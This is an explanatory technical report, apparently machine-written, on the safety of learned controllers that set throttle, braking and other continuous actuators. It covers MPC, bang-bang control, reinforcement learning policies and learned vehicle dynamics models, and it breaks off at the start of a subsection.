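# Planning with continuous controls: the safety of learned controllers that set throttle, brakes and other real-valued actuators

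## Background: how a controller turns a plan into throttle and brake commands

A controller is a device or program that calculates what command to send to a machine, many times a second. In a car, the commands go to the throttle or electric motor, the brakes and the steering motor. These are actuators, devices that turn commands into physical action. Some controllers choose between only two settings, as when a thermostat switches a boiler on or off. Others can choose any value in a range, such as how hard to brake. Engineers call such a range a continuous action space.

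For a long time, people used equations of motion to write the rule that picks the value by hand. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), machine learning has grown over the past decade from a research interest into a practical approach for many real systems. Safety depends partly on the value the learned program picks and partly on what happens to that value on its way to the wheels.

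### A car, a stop line and five terms

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stop line 50 m ahead. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 8 m/s each second (8 m/s²).

The state of the car is the set of quantities that one needs in order to predict its motion. Here two are enough, the distance d to the line and the speed v. The command u is the deceleration that the controller requests, anywhere from 0 to 8 m/s². The dynamics are the rule by which the present state and the command determine the next state. Over a short time step Δt:

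v′ = v − u·Δt

d′ = d − v·Δt + ½·u·Δt²

Schoellig and colleagues write the general form as x′ = f(x, u, w), where x is the state and w represents disturbances such as a slope or a gust of wind. The cost is a number that scores an outcome, with lower scores being better. For this car, it might increase with how far from the line the car stops and how harshly it brakes. Feedback means the controller measures the state again after acting and uses the new measurement to choose the next command.

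How hard should the car brake? Under a constant deceleration a the speed falls evenly to zero, so the average speed is v/2, the stop takes v/a seconds, and the car covers v²/(2a) metres. Setting that distance equal to d gives

a = v²/(2d) = 20²/(2 × 50) = 4 m/s².

The stop takes 5 s and uses half of the available braking. At the full 8 m/s², the car needs 25 m to stop, which leaves 25 m to spare. The car covers that spare distance in 1.25 s at 20 m/s, so if the controller starts braking any later than that, the car cannot stop before the line.

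The figure of 4 m/s² holds only for the state that produced it. One second later the controller has a new speed and a new distance, and the formula gives a new answer that depends on what the brakes did in the meantime:

| Deceleration during the first second | Speed after 1 s | Distance left | Braking now needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 16 m/s | 32 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 17 m/s | 31.5 m | 4.6 m/s² |
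| none | 20 m/s | 30 m | 6.7 m/s² |

This recomputation corrects most of an error that no one has diagnosed. Suppose worn brakes deliver only three quarters of the deceleration the controller requests. If the controller computes a request of 4 m/s² once and never updates it, the car slows at 3 m/s² and stops almost 17 m past the line. If the controller keeps recomputing, it raises its request as the car nears the line, and the car stops about 1 m past it. The car still overshoots because the request reaches its maximum of 8 m/s² some 3 m before the line, when the car is moving at about 7 m/s, and the worn brakes deliver only 6 m/s². But the feedback acts late and needs spare braking capacity.

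### Policies, planners and the MPC loop

The formula above, capped at 8 m/s², is a complete controller. It is a policy, meaning a function that maps the current state or observation directly to a command. A neural network that takes camera images and outputs a braking value is also a policy, but it uses millions of fitted numbers instead of one line of algebra.

A planner instead searches for a sequence of commands by predicting the consequences of candidates. It needs a model of the dynamics, a cost function, and a horizon, which is how far ahead it predicts. The usual method is model predictive control (MPC), which chemical plants and oil refineries have used since the 1980s. For the stopping car, the MPC loop works as follows.

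1. Measure the state: 50 m to the line, 20 m/s.
2. Predict where each candidate sequence leads. Steady braking at 2 m/s² ends 50 m beyond the line, at 4 m/s² on the line, at 6 m/s² about 17 m short of it.
3. Choose the sequence with the lowest cost, here steady braking at 4 m/s².
4. Execute only the first command of that sequence, for perhaps a tenth of a second.
5. Repeat from a new measurement. If the brakes delivered 4 m/s², the car is now 48.02 m from the line at 19.6 m/s, and the best request is still 4.00. If they delivered 3 m/s², it has risen to 4.04.

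The planner computes five seconds of braking, executes only the first tenth of a second, and then plans again, because new measurements can replace the predictions that the rest of the plan depends on.

Safety depends on both the horizon and the cost. At this speed, a planner with a 1 s horizon predicts only 20 m ahead. If the car keeps its speed, the line enters the prediction when it is 20 m away, and stopping in that distance takes 10 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. With a 2 s horizon, the line enters at 40 m, and 5 m/s² is enough. A cost that grows with distance from the line in either direction treats stopping a metre short and stopping a metre over as equally bad, although only the second puts the car into the junction. Designers can express that difference as a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as d ≥ 0 throughout.

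The definitions of policy and planner overlap. An MPC loop also maps a state to a command, and control engineers often use "policy" for any feedback controller, as Schoellig and colleagues do. They also describe a common hybrid, in which engineers run a computationally demanding MPC offline, record its choices, and train a neural network to imitate them. The network computes commands faster and in constant time, but it doesn't explicitly compare possible futures before acting. It therefore leaves engineers only the command to inspect afterwards, without the predicted trajectory and cost-function value that a planner produces. In the rest of this report, "policy" means the direct map from state to command, and "planner" means the search.

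### From a path to brake pressure

The command so far has been a deceleration, which no part of a car can set directly. Several layers lie between the plan and the tyres, and each converts one quantity into another.

In the open-source driving system Autoware, a planning component supplies a reference trajectory, which is a path with timing. According to Autoware's *Control component design*, a trajectory follower turns this into a steering angle and a target acceleration. By default, it uses model predictive control (MPC) for steering and a PID controller for speed. A PID controller is a classical rule that corrects in proportion to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A "command gate" then picks one source of commands (the follower, a remote operator or an emergency routine) and limits abnormal values. None of these steps uses pedal positions or brake pressures,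 so the same code can drive different vehicles.

The next layer is specific to the vehicle. Autoware's *Vehicle interface* distinguishes vehicles that accept speed, acceleration and steering angle directly from those that need lower-level commands such as motor torque, voltage or pedal pressure. For the second kind, an adapter looks up the pedal value in a table indexed by speed and desired acceleration. A calibration tool can fill in this table from driving data, so even a conventional stack may contain a small fitted model close to the actuator.

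The brake hydraulics turn the pedal value into pressure, which produces torque at the wheels. *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level*, a study of adaptive cruise control, gives the brake torque at one wheel as the product of the brake pressure, the piston area, the effective radius of the brake and a friction factor. For example, a 1,500 kg car that slows at 4 m/s² needs 6,000 N at the tyres. If its wheels have a radius of 0.3 m and share the braking equally, which is not quite true of real cars, each brake must supply 450 N·m. With a piston area of 25 cm², a brake radius of 13 cm and a friction factor of 0.7, the required pressure is about 20 bar. If the friction factor drops by a quarter, as in the worn-brake case above, the same pressure slows the car at only 3 m/s², and the controller's output would not show the change.

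According to the same study, in most vehicles the electronic stability control (ESC) builds this pressure for the cruise controller. The ESC also stops the car from spinning, and the anti-lock system (ABS) releases pressure when a wheel is about to lock. Autoware's control modules assume that both are present. An older design in *Performance, Robustness, and Durability of an Automatic Brake System (2004)* sets the pressure with pulse-width-modulated solenoid valves, so smooth deceleration can depend on valves that only switch rapidly between open and closed.

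### Where present systems put the learned part

Most current research systems place the learned part at the top and have it produce a trajectory. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls this the dominant interface for networks that drive from sensor data. One reason is that an evaluator can check a trajectory for collisions or discomfort against recorded drives, whereas the effect of a throttle value depends on the state of the vehicle and the controller beneath. *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the preference also reinforces itself, because several recent benchmarks accept only trajectories, which makes networks that output throttle, steering and brake commands harder to train and compare.

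NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1 produces output one step closer to the throttle and brakes. Its network predicts 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature (how tightly the path bends), one for each tenth of a second (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). For the stopping car, an ideal output would be 50 pairs of −4 m/s² and zero curvature, followed by 14 pairs of zeros. A simple motion model converts the pairs into a trajectory, and lower-level vehicle controllers typically smooth their input. The developers first trained the network on raw positions and found that sensor noise often hindered training. *AutoE2E* (2026) uses the same output format with a much smaller planning network.

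In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from the company comma, a learned network has gradually taken over work that an MPC used to do. The program is already used on the road, under a human driver's supervision. In earlier versions, a network predicted the path a human would take, and a hand-tuned MPC worked out how to reach that path. With *openpilot 0.10*, released in 2025, comma removed the MPC from steering and from speed control in the "Experimental" mode, so the network supplies a trajectory that starts from the car's current state. The more conservative "Chill" mode kept a classical rule for following the car ahead. *openpilot 0.11* followed in 2026 with a driving policy trained entirely inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next camera frames from past frames and an action. The world model has two billion parameters and is used only in training.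 The car runs a small policy that does not search over imagined futures while driving.

In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) work at a still lower level, replacing the usual hand-tuned tracking controller with a learned one that outputs throttle, brake and steering values 20 times a second. On Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, it scored 86.7, 3.3 points above a widely used alternative, and nearly halved the mean jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). This is about as close as the recent driving literature comes to acting directly on the actuators, but it is still not fully direct. In their vehicle model, a limiter first restricts how fast each command can change, and the powertrain and brakes then respond with a lag.

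Direct action is therefore a matter of degree. It depends on which quantity the learned part sets and which layers remain between that quantity and the force on the road. Those layers can protect the car or endanger it. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports a case from a simulator in which researchers gave openpilot's raw plan to a tracking controller that followed positions and had no penalty on steering. When the plan required more deceleration than the brakes could give, the controller used the steering to make up the difference and spun the car. This happened in 32 of 433 test scenes. Neither the network nor the tracking controller was faulty by its own standard, but the controller had no sensible way to fall short of a plan that the car could not follow. As a remedy, the researchers added a layer that keeps the path but recomputes the timing within limits on braking and jerk.

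### Two questions

The following sections cover two questions about such controllers. The first is predictability, or whether someone can work out beforehand what the controller will do. With the formula v²/(2d), anyone with a calculator can do this for every speed and distance. The second is reliability, or whether the controller does the right thing often enough, given how serious a failure would be.

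Whether a controller's braking is predictable and whether it stops the car in time are separate questions. A controller that always brakes at 3 m/s² is perfectly predictable, but if it starts braking at 20 m/s, 50 m from the stop line, it overruns the line every time. A learned policy might stop at the line in all of ten thousand trials even though nobody could have predicted its braking. The case for trusting it then depends entirely on how closely the trials resemble the next approach.

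Evidence that a controller is reliable also has to come from tests in which its own commands affect what it faces next. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), which describes openpilot's training method, compares a policy trained only on recorded human driving with two trained in simulators, where each policy's actions changed what it saw next. On 1,500 held-out recordings, the first policy came closest to the human trajectories, with an average error of 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394, but it was the only one that failed when the policies had to drive in simulation. A small error stays small on a recording because the next frame shows what the human did, whereas in a moving car the next frame shows the consequences of the error.

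## How continuous control differs from on/off control

A thermostat that can only switch a boiler on or off is a familiar example of on/off control. If it were set to 20 °C and switched the boiler on below that temperature and off above it, small fluctuations around 20 °C would keep triggering switches. Designers therefore add a dead band. The boiler comes on when the room cools to 19.5 °C, goes off when it warms to 20.5 °C, and stays as it is in between. Engineers call this dependence on the previous state hysteresis.

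A thermostat that can only switch a boiler on or off cannot hold a room at a constant temperature. If the room warms by 3 °C an hour with the boiler on and cools by 1 °C an hour with it off, a dead band of 1 °C between the switching temperatures makes the temperature rise for 20 minutes, fall for 60, and start again. A dead band of 0.2 °C would keep the room closer to the target, but the boiler would start every 16 minutes instead of every 80. A boiler with adjustable output avoids this trade-off because it could run steadily at a quarter of its power in the same room, exactly replacing the heat the room loses.

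### Braking with a switch

The car from the previous section is 50 m from the line and moving at 20 m/s. If its brake has only two settings, released and 8 m/s², the controller should switch exactly 25 m from the line, the distance that full braking needs. If it switches 0.2 s late, the car travels another 4 m before braking and stops 4 m past the line, because the brake has no stronger setting to make up for the delay. If the brakes are worn and deliver only 6 m/s², the car needs 33 m to stop and ends up 8 m past the line even when the controller switches on time.

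With graded braking planned from 50 m before the line, the same 0.2 s delay leaves the car 46 m to stop. The controller raises its deceleration request from 4 to 4.35 m/s², and the car still stops at the line. With the worn brakes, the car overshoots by about 1 m, as calculated earlier.

Much of that advantage comes from starting to brake at 50 m instead of 25 m, which an on/off brake can also do. Suppose the controller applies the brake when the deceleration it needs, v²/(2d), reaches 4.4 m/s² and releases it when that falls to 3.6 m/s², like a thermostat with a dead band around 4 m/s². The car coasts for 0.23 s, brakes for 0.45 s, coasts for 0.41 s and so on. It stops at the line after 5 s, just as it would under steady braking. But each pulse subjects the passengers to twice the deceleration of the steady stop, and the pulses become more frequent as the car nears the line. The eighth cycle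 of braking and coasting lasts only 0.2 s. Pulsing works well when something downstream smooths it, as in the older brake system described earlier, whose valves only open and close.

### Checking a list and checking a range

An on/off brake has two commands in any state, so a program can predict the result of each and forbid the one that leads to an overrun. For this car, the program forbids "release" whenever the distance to the line is at most v²/16 plus a margin.

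When braking can take any value from 0 to 8 m/s², the possible levels can't be listed and checked one by one, because there is always another level between any two. A check has to cover whole intervals at once. This is easy for a single brake because harder braking always shortens the stopping distance, so if 4 m/s² is enough, every higher level is too. The same reasoning doesn't work for steering, because a car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side but hit it at the steering angle halfway between. A later section discusses this problem.

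On/off control has a finite list of commands, but speed and distance still vary continuously. This limits its advantage, because verifying the rule still means showing that it holds for infinitely many states.

Engineers can also replace the range with a grid of settings, which they call discretisation. Nine settings from 0 to 8 m/s² leave a rounding error of up to 0.5 m/s². A car that needed 4 m/s² and got 3.5 throughout would overrun the line by 7 m, though feedback would remove most of that. The harder problem is the number of actuators. With k settings on each of m actuators, there are k^m combined commands:

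| Actuators | 2 settings each | 9 settings each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a brake) | 2 | 9 |
| 3 (throttle, brake, steering) | 8 | 729 |
| 6 (a simulated two-legged walker) | 64 | 531,441 |
| 12 (a simulated four-legged robot) | 4,096 | about 282 billion |
| 38 (a simulated dog) | about 275 billion | about 1.8 × 10³⁶ |

*Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) describes the usual way to avoid scoring every combination of actuator settings. A network scores the settings of each actuator separately, and the controller picks the best setting for each. Twelve actuators with nine settings each then need only 108 scores. This method is exact only if the actuators don't affect one another, and in a car they do. Suppose the tyres can supply at most 8 m/s² of acceleration in any direction. The car can brake or corner at 6 m/s², but doing both at once takes √(6²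 + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s². Checking each actuator separately would therefore approve a command that makes the car slide.

Recent robot experiments suggest that such combinations matter more than the rounding. In *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) trained robot-arm policies to imitate demonstrations, using either continuous values or a grid of 512 settings for each coordinate of the motion. On a set of simulated household tasks, policies that refined their prediction over several passes succeeded 53.9% of the time with the grid and 52.7% with continuous values. Policies that predicted everything in a single pass did worse with the grid, at 27.1% against 38.8%. Yi and colleagues trace this to independent choices that don't fit together, such as the start of one movement followed by the end of another. When they sharpened each prediction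 towards its most likely setting, success rose to 49.2% with the same grid. The grid was also competitive in three tasks on real robots, including opening pen caps.

A fine grid of settings can control a robot about as well as a continuous range, but it can allow too many commands to check one by one. With 512 settings on each of six coordinates of motion, the robot has about 18 quadrillion possible commands at every time step. The safety benefit of being able to check every command is limited to controllers with few settings and few actuators.

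An engineer can test both positions of an on/off gas valve, and a spring can close the valve when the power fails, so the safe state needs no calculation. A car has no equally clear safe state. Full braking comes closest, but it is dangerous with a lorry close behind. The disadvantage of on/off control is that force arrives in full steps, which jolt the machine and its passengers, and that the controlled quantity keeps overshooting its target. Frequent switching also wears parts out.

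### Why a continuous controller may act like a switch

A controller that can choose any value in a range may still use only the two extremes. This is called bang-bang control, and in some problems it is optimal. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from the 1950s, explains why by giving a condition that the best command must meet at every instant. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) applies the principle to three different cost functions.

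Let a be the command, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and let the state s change at the rate f(s) + g(s)·a. The controller tries to collect as much as possible, over time, of r(s) − c(a), where r rewards good states and c is the cost of the command itself. The principle combines these into one quantity, the Hamiltonian:

H = r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)·a)

The new symbol p is the costate. It measures how much a small change in the state now would add to the reward collected later. The principle requires the best command to make H as large as possible at every instant. Only two terms contain a, so the command has to maximise

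σ·a − c(a), where σ = p·g(s).

The number σ is the benefit of pushing slightly harder in the positive direction. What follows depends on the cost.

- With no cost on the command, σ·a is a straight line, and a straight line is highest at one of its ends. The best command is +1 when σ is positive and −1 when it is negative.
- With a cost proportional to the command's size, |a|, pushing pays only if σ is above 1 or below −1, and then it pays to push fully. The result is "bang-off-bang" control, with three settings. Fuel use is the standard example.
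- With a cost on the square, a², the expression is a curve with its peak at a = σ/2. The command varies smoothly with σ and reaches its limit only when σ reaches 2 or −2.

| σ | No cost | Cost \|a\| | Cost a² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | +1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | +1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | +1 | +1 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The top two rows matter most for predictability. A slight measurement error could shift σ a little, which can reverse the whole command when the command has no cost but barely moves it under the squared cost. The size of this effect also depends on the weight w. With a cost of w·a², the peak lies at σ/(2w), so a very small w leaves only a narrow band of σ in which the command takes intermediate values.

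Driving as fast as possible is a problem of the first type. Suppose a car must travel 100 m from rest to a stop, with at most 4 m/s² of acceleration and 8 m/s² of braking. The quickest way is full throttle for 66.7 m and full braking for the rest, which takes 8.7 s. Any gentler command takes longer. Similarly, the car in the running example reaches the stop line soonest if it holds 20 m/s for another 25 m and then brakes fully. It arrives after 3.75 s instead of 5 s, but with no braking in reserve.

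In some problems σ stays at zero for a while, a stretch that control theorists call a singular arc. The principle then doesn't determine the command, and the best choice may be an intermediate value that holds the system where it is. A controller restricted to the extremes can only imitate that value by switching back and forth, and it may have to switch infinitely often in a finite time, which is called chattering. In the pulsed brake example above, each cycle is 9/11 as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many fit into the 5 s before the car stops. A real controller updates at fixed intervals, so it switches at most once per update, and engineers often use "chattering" for any such rapid switching.

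Origer, De Wagter and colleagues (2023), in *Guidance & Control Networks for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight*, computed the best flights for a small drone under 20 different trade-offs between flight time and the squared motor command. When only the squared command counted, the motor commands were smooth and an example flight took 1.65 s. When only time counted, the commands were bang-bang, jumping between their minimum and maximum, and the same flight took 1.2 s. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the best commands for each trade-off. Its average error was 1.12% for the smooth commands and 8.37% for the bang-bang ones, because a network finds sudden jumps hard to reproduce. In simulation, the networks for the two fastest settings had trouble keeping the drone stable even without disturbances. The larger errors in bang-bang flights are also harder to correct, because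 a drone that already runs its motors at their limits has little thrust left.

### Learned policies that use only the extremes

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The policy usually draws each command from a bell curve over the whole range, but people who trained such policies had noticed for years that they favoured extreme commands. In a 2021 study, Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss for each actuator, so the policy could choose only the minimum or the maximum. With N actuators, that leaves 2^N possible commands.

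They compared the two versions on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a widely used set of simulated bodies. Two tasks involved swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and one involved spinning an object with a finger. In the other five, a cheetah, a dog, a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker had to walk or run. They used four learning algorithms. PPO, SAC and MPO learn directly from the measured state, while DreamerV2 learns a model of the scene from images and trains its policy on the model's predictions.

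Across most tasks and algorithms, the coin-toss policies, which could use only the two ends of each control's range, performed about as well as the ordinary ones. They lost reward on the cart task that penalizes large commands, because they could not apply a small force to keep the pole balanced. The SAC version was also weaker on the cart tasks generally, and the DreamerV2 version did badly on the finger task. The ordinary policies could use the whole range but often used the ends anyway, especially with the finger, the walker and the four-legged robot.

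Good results could also have come from better exploration during training, since extreme commands move a body further and produce more outcomes for the program to learn from. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained new policies to copy a fully trained ordinary policy. The copies restricted to extreme commands performed well on every task except the humanoid. This suggests that the ordinary policies had relied mostly on extremes, and that their intermediate values made little difference to the score.

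Most of these tasks do not penalize the command, so the result is roughly what Pontryagin's principle predicts. The study found that penalizing large or changing commands was only a partial remedy. It made the policies smoother, but the resulting gaits were only slightly more robust, and the four-legged robot scored lower on its original task. Where rewards were rare, a large penalty could stop learning altogether. The ordinary policies learned to avoid the penalty by using small commands, so they never moved enough to find the reward. The coin-toss policies could not choose small commands, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks.

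Seyde and colleagues also tested robustness, since engineers often expect abrupt commands to cause instability when sensors are poor. They trained both versions on bodies with altered mass, shape, friction or damping. They then took policies trained under ideal sensing and disturbed them by cutting the control rate to between a tenth and a quarter of its original value, delaying every reading by six steps, adding noise, and making sensors freeze or drop to zero for five steps at a time. The two versions held up about equally well. They suggest that the inertia of the simulated bodies smooths the jumps. For example, a brake that flips between 0 and 8 m/s² every tenth of a second changes a car's speed by only 0.8 m/s each time, and the car's position changes even more smoothly.

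This is good evidence about what the benchmark rewards but weak evidence about real machines. Simulated motors don't overheat and simulated gears don't wear, so the scores don't reflect the damage that leads engineers to avoid such commands. The study warns that its policies could damage real systems.

### What later work adds

Simulations since then have partly confirmed the finding. Nooranbakht and colleagues retrained two of the coin-toss policies on eight simulated tasks. The MPO version scored highest on both walker tasks, with 738 against 713 for the next best method when running and 967 against 957 when walking. It fell well behind on a swimming task, with 485 against 715, and the PPO version did poorly on almost every task. All the competing methods also used grids of settings, so the comparison shows that extreme commands can be enough for some tasks, but it does not test them against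 a full range of commands.

The quantity that the command sets also matters. In *Growing Q-Networks* (2024), Seyde, Werner and colleagues started with two settings per actuator and added more during training, up to nine. With penalties on large commands, the final policies were at least as smooth as those from a leading continuous method. But on a simulated robot arm whose commands set velocities, performance was poor with two settings and became good only after more were added. Inertia turns a jump in commanded force or acceleration into a gradual change of speed, but this smoothing is missing when the command sets the speed itself.

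Training tends to produce abrupt commands unless something discourages them. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid fluctuations in the command to earn more reward, and the resulting policies can fail on real robots. In *Athena-WBC* (2026), removing the smoothness penalties from the reward let a humanoid's policy successfully follow a larger number of unfamiliar recorded movements, but it raised the measured rate of change of the commands from 0.54 to 1.46. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, however, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) obtained much smoother commands without losing task performance.

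Abrupt changes in a continuous control signal can quickly damage hardware. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, built a real version of the cart and pole, with a motor that accepts any voltage from −10 to 10 V. They trained a policy that successfully swung the pole up in simulation. On the real cart, the voltage jumped from −6.5 to 9.1 V within 0.02 s. The cart slipped as it reversed, its plastic wheel broke, and the researchers stopped the test after about two seconds.

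Xu and Tran's reward included a small squared penalty on the voltage, which came to 1 point per step at full voltage, compared with 10 points for a pole hanging straight down. With so small a weight w, the formula σ/(2w) rarely gives a voltage between the extremes. The simulation also had no noise. When Xu and Tran later added a moderate amount, the same violent switching appeared, so a noisier test could have revealed the fault before it broke the wheel. They then filtered the commands and varied the simulated motor during training, and one of the retrained policies worked on the real cart. A separate policy for balancing the pole had worked on the hardware from the start with no voltage penalty, so leaving out the penalty doesn't always produce destructive commands.

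Abrupt commands can also be useful. *MonoRace* (2026), by Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, describes a racing drone whose neural network sends commands straight to the motors 500 times a second and can take a motor from 0 to 100% in 2 ms. The drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025 and reached 100 km/h. Its designers removed the usual inner control loops because those behave unpredictably when the motors are close to their limits. The network that won the time trial completed five of its seven flights, whereas a slower network completed 88% of 43. Both of the faster network's crashes happened when the accelerometer exceeded its range of 16 g during violent manoeuvres. The designers penalised changes in the command when training the two fastest networks, but not when training the four slower ones.

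## Learned models of how the vehicle responds

The planner predicted the stopping car's motion using v′ = v − u·Δt, which assumes that the brakes deliver exactly the deceleration the controller requests. Brakes wear and roads slope, so engineers often fit the prediction rule to recorded driving instead. This fitted rule is a learned dynamics model, which approximates the car's true dynamics.

### Fitting a model to logged driving

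The car logs its state, the command and the state one step later many times a second. Engineers choose a formula with adjustable numbers, use it to predict the next state for each row of the log, and adjust the numbers to minimize the average squared error.

The simplest useful model of the brakes has one adjustable number, k, the fraction of the requested deceleration that the brakes deliver. It predicts the next speed as v′ = v − k·u·Δt, where v is the current speed, u is the requested deceleration and Δt is the time step. Suppose requests of 2, 4 and 6 m/s² produced decelerations of 1.5, 2.9 and 4.5 m/s². The best-fitting k is the sum of request times result, divided by the sum of squared requests: (3 + 11.6 + 27)/(4 + 16 + 36) ≈ 0.74. For a request of 8 m/s², the model then predicts 5.9 m/s², although the data include no braking that hard. If the tyres start to slide at 5 m/s², this prediction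 is wrong, and the data can't reveal the error because every measured deceleration was below 5 m/s².

A neural network replaces k with thousands of numbers, which a training program adjusts in small steps to reduce the error. Schoellig and colleagues describe a common variant in which the network learns only the residual, the part of the recorded next state that a physics formula fails to predict.

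A planner needs predictions many steps ahead. It usually gets them from a rollout, which feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input. Fitting one-step predictions doesn't test rollouts, so engineers may train on rollouts directly. They start the model from a logged state, apply the logged commands for several seconds, and penalise the error along the whole trajectory. Alternatively, they can train a separate predictor for each future step, which avoids feeding predictions back.

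*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these three options for linear systems. With plenty of data and measurements of the whole state, the ordinary one-step fit had the lowest prediction error. When the measurements left out part of the state, separate multi-step predictors could be much more accurate. A road car is closer to the second case, since it has no sensor for the grip of the road ahead. But separate predictors have to learn how the present state relates to a distant future one, which *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) points out can be harder than learning a single step.

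### Physics, neural networks and hybrids

A pure physics model has few adjustable numbers, each standing for a physical property such as the car's mass. It fails where its equations leave something out. According to *DynSSM* (2026), the simplest vehicle models omit tyre slip and the limits of friction. *CAPE* (2026) reports that such models diverge significantly from real vehicles at high acceleration and near the friction limit, where emergency braking takes place. More detailed models include a tyre formula, but *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that fitting the formula takes extensive experiments on costly test machines.

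A purely neural model can represent effects that nobody has written an equation for. It is weakest in states missing from its training data, where its predictions may be physically impossible.

A hybrid model keeps the physics and adds a learned correction. *Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (Zhou and Köhler, 2026) compared the approaches on recordings from a full-sized autonomous racing car. The models predicted forward speed and turning rate one step ahead. The measurements did not include the car's sideways speed, so each method had to infer it or do without it.

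| Model | Error on training data (× 10⁻⁴) | Error on held-out data (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 3.2 | 32.5 |
| Physics, 16 fitted parameters | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Hybrid | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Physics, with a network varying the parameters over time | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The neural network fitted its training data better than the fixed physics model, but its error was ten times as large on data it had not seen. The hybrid's error was 31% lower than with physics alone in both columns. The comparison is imperfect because the neural network used a different fitting method and had an internal state of only three values. The last row also suggests that the real car's behaviour changed during the recordings, which no model with fixed parameters can capture.

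Accurate predictions don't guarantee correct parameters either. In a simulation where the true values were known, one method that Zhou and Köhler tested had a very small prediction error, yet its physical parameters were wrong by 23% on average. Their own method reduced the average parameter error to 7.5%. Errors in several parameters can offset one another in familiar driving but may no longer do so in other conditions.

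Some changes are hard for every type of model to account for because they don't appear in its inputs. The table below is for a 1,500 kg car that delivers exactly what the controller requests when it is empty and on flat, dry asphalt. The friction values for wet roads come from *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for driving world models, and the other values are calculated.

| Change | Result of requesting 4 m/s² | Result of requesting 8 m/s² |
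|---|---|---|
| 300 kg of extra load | 3.3 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
| 5% downhill slope | 3.5 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |
| Wet asphalt (friction coefficient 0.70) | 4.0 m/s² | 6.9 m/s² |
| Wet stone (friction coefficient 0.50) | 4.0 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |

Extra load and slopes affect even gentle braking, so a controller can detect them early. But a car responds almost the same way on wet roads as on dry ones until it brakes hard. A planner that expects to slow at 8 m/s², and so starts braking 25 m from the line, overruns it by about 16 m on wet stone. The late appearance of this effect is one reason friction is difficult to measure or estimate, as *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (2026) observes. Instead of estimating friction, the paper's method pools recordings from different friction levels.

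### How small errors add up

Suppose the model's one-step error is never more than ε. The second prediction starts from the slightly wrong state that the first one produced, so its error combines the first error, which the model may magnify, with a new error of up to ε.

The Lipschitz constant L limits the magnification. If the model applies the same command to two different states, the predicted next states are at most L times as far apart as the starting states, and L is the smallest number for which this always holds. A gap can grow by up to 10% per step if L is 1.1, and shrinks by at least 10% per step if L is 0.9.

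Let f be the true dynamics, f̂ the model, x the true state, x̂ the predicted one, and e the distance between them after k steps. The argument, which *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) sets out in this form, splits the next error in two:

e_{k+1} = |f̂(x̂, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ |f̂(x̂, u) − f̂(x, u)| + |f̂(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ L·e_k + ε

Starting from a perfectly measured state, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps, the sum is

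e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply H·ε when L is exactly 1. For ε = 0.01, the bound gives:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proved an early version of the bound on multi-step prediction error, for models that predict probabilities. A later version in *SJEPA* (2026) also accounts for error in the starting state, which can grow by a factor of L^H over H steps, where L is the model's Lipschitz constant. With L = 1.1 and 50 steps, that factor is about 117.

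The bound describes the worst case and can be very loose. For the stopping car, with steps of 0.1 s, we can measure the distance between two states as the larger of their difference in position, in metres, and their difference in speed, in metres per second. Two cars that differ by 1 m and 1 m/s can differ by 1.1 m one step later, so L is 1.1. If the model is wrong by 0.01 m and 0.01 m/s at every step, the bound for a 5 s stop is 11.6 m. But even if those errors are always in the worst direction, the final position error is only 1.7 m, because in this car an error in position grows only through errors in speed, not by itself.

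Engineers can calculate an upper limit on L for a neural network by multiplying the norms of its layers (a norm measures how much a layer can stretch its input), and they can cap those norms during training, as Schoellig and colleagues explain. But if the vehicle itself magnifies differences and the cap prevents the model from doing the same, ε will be larger.

### Braking with a model that is wrong

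Replanning limits this accumulation but doesn't correct the model. The earlier example covered only one case of worn brakes, and varying the brake strength shows how far feedback alone can compensate.

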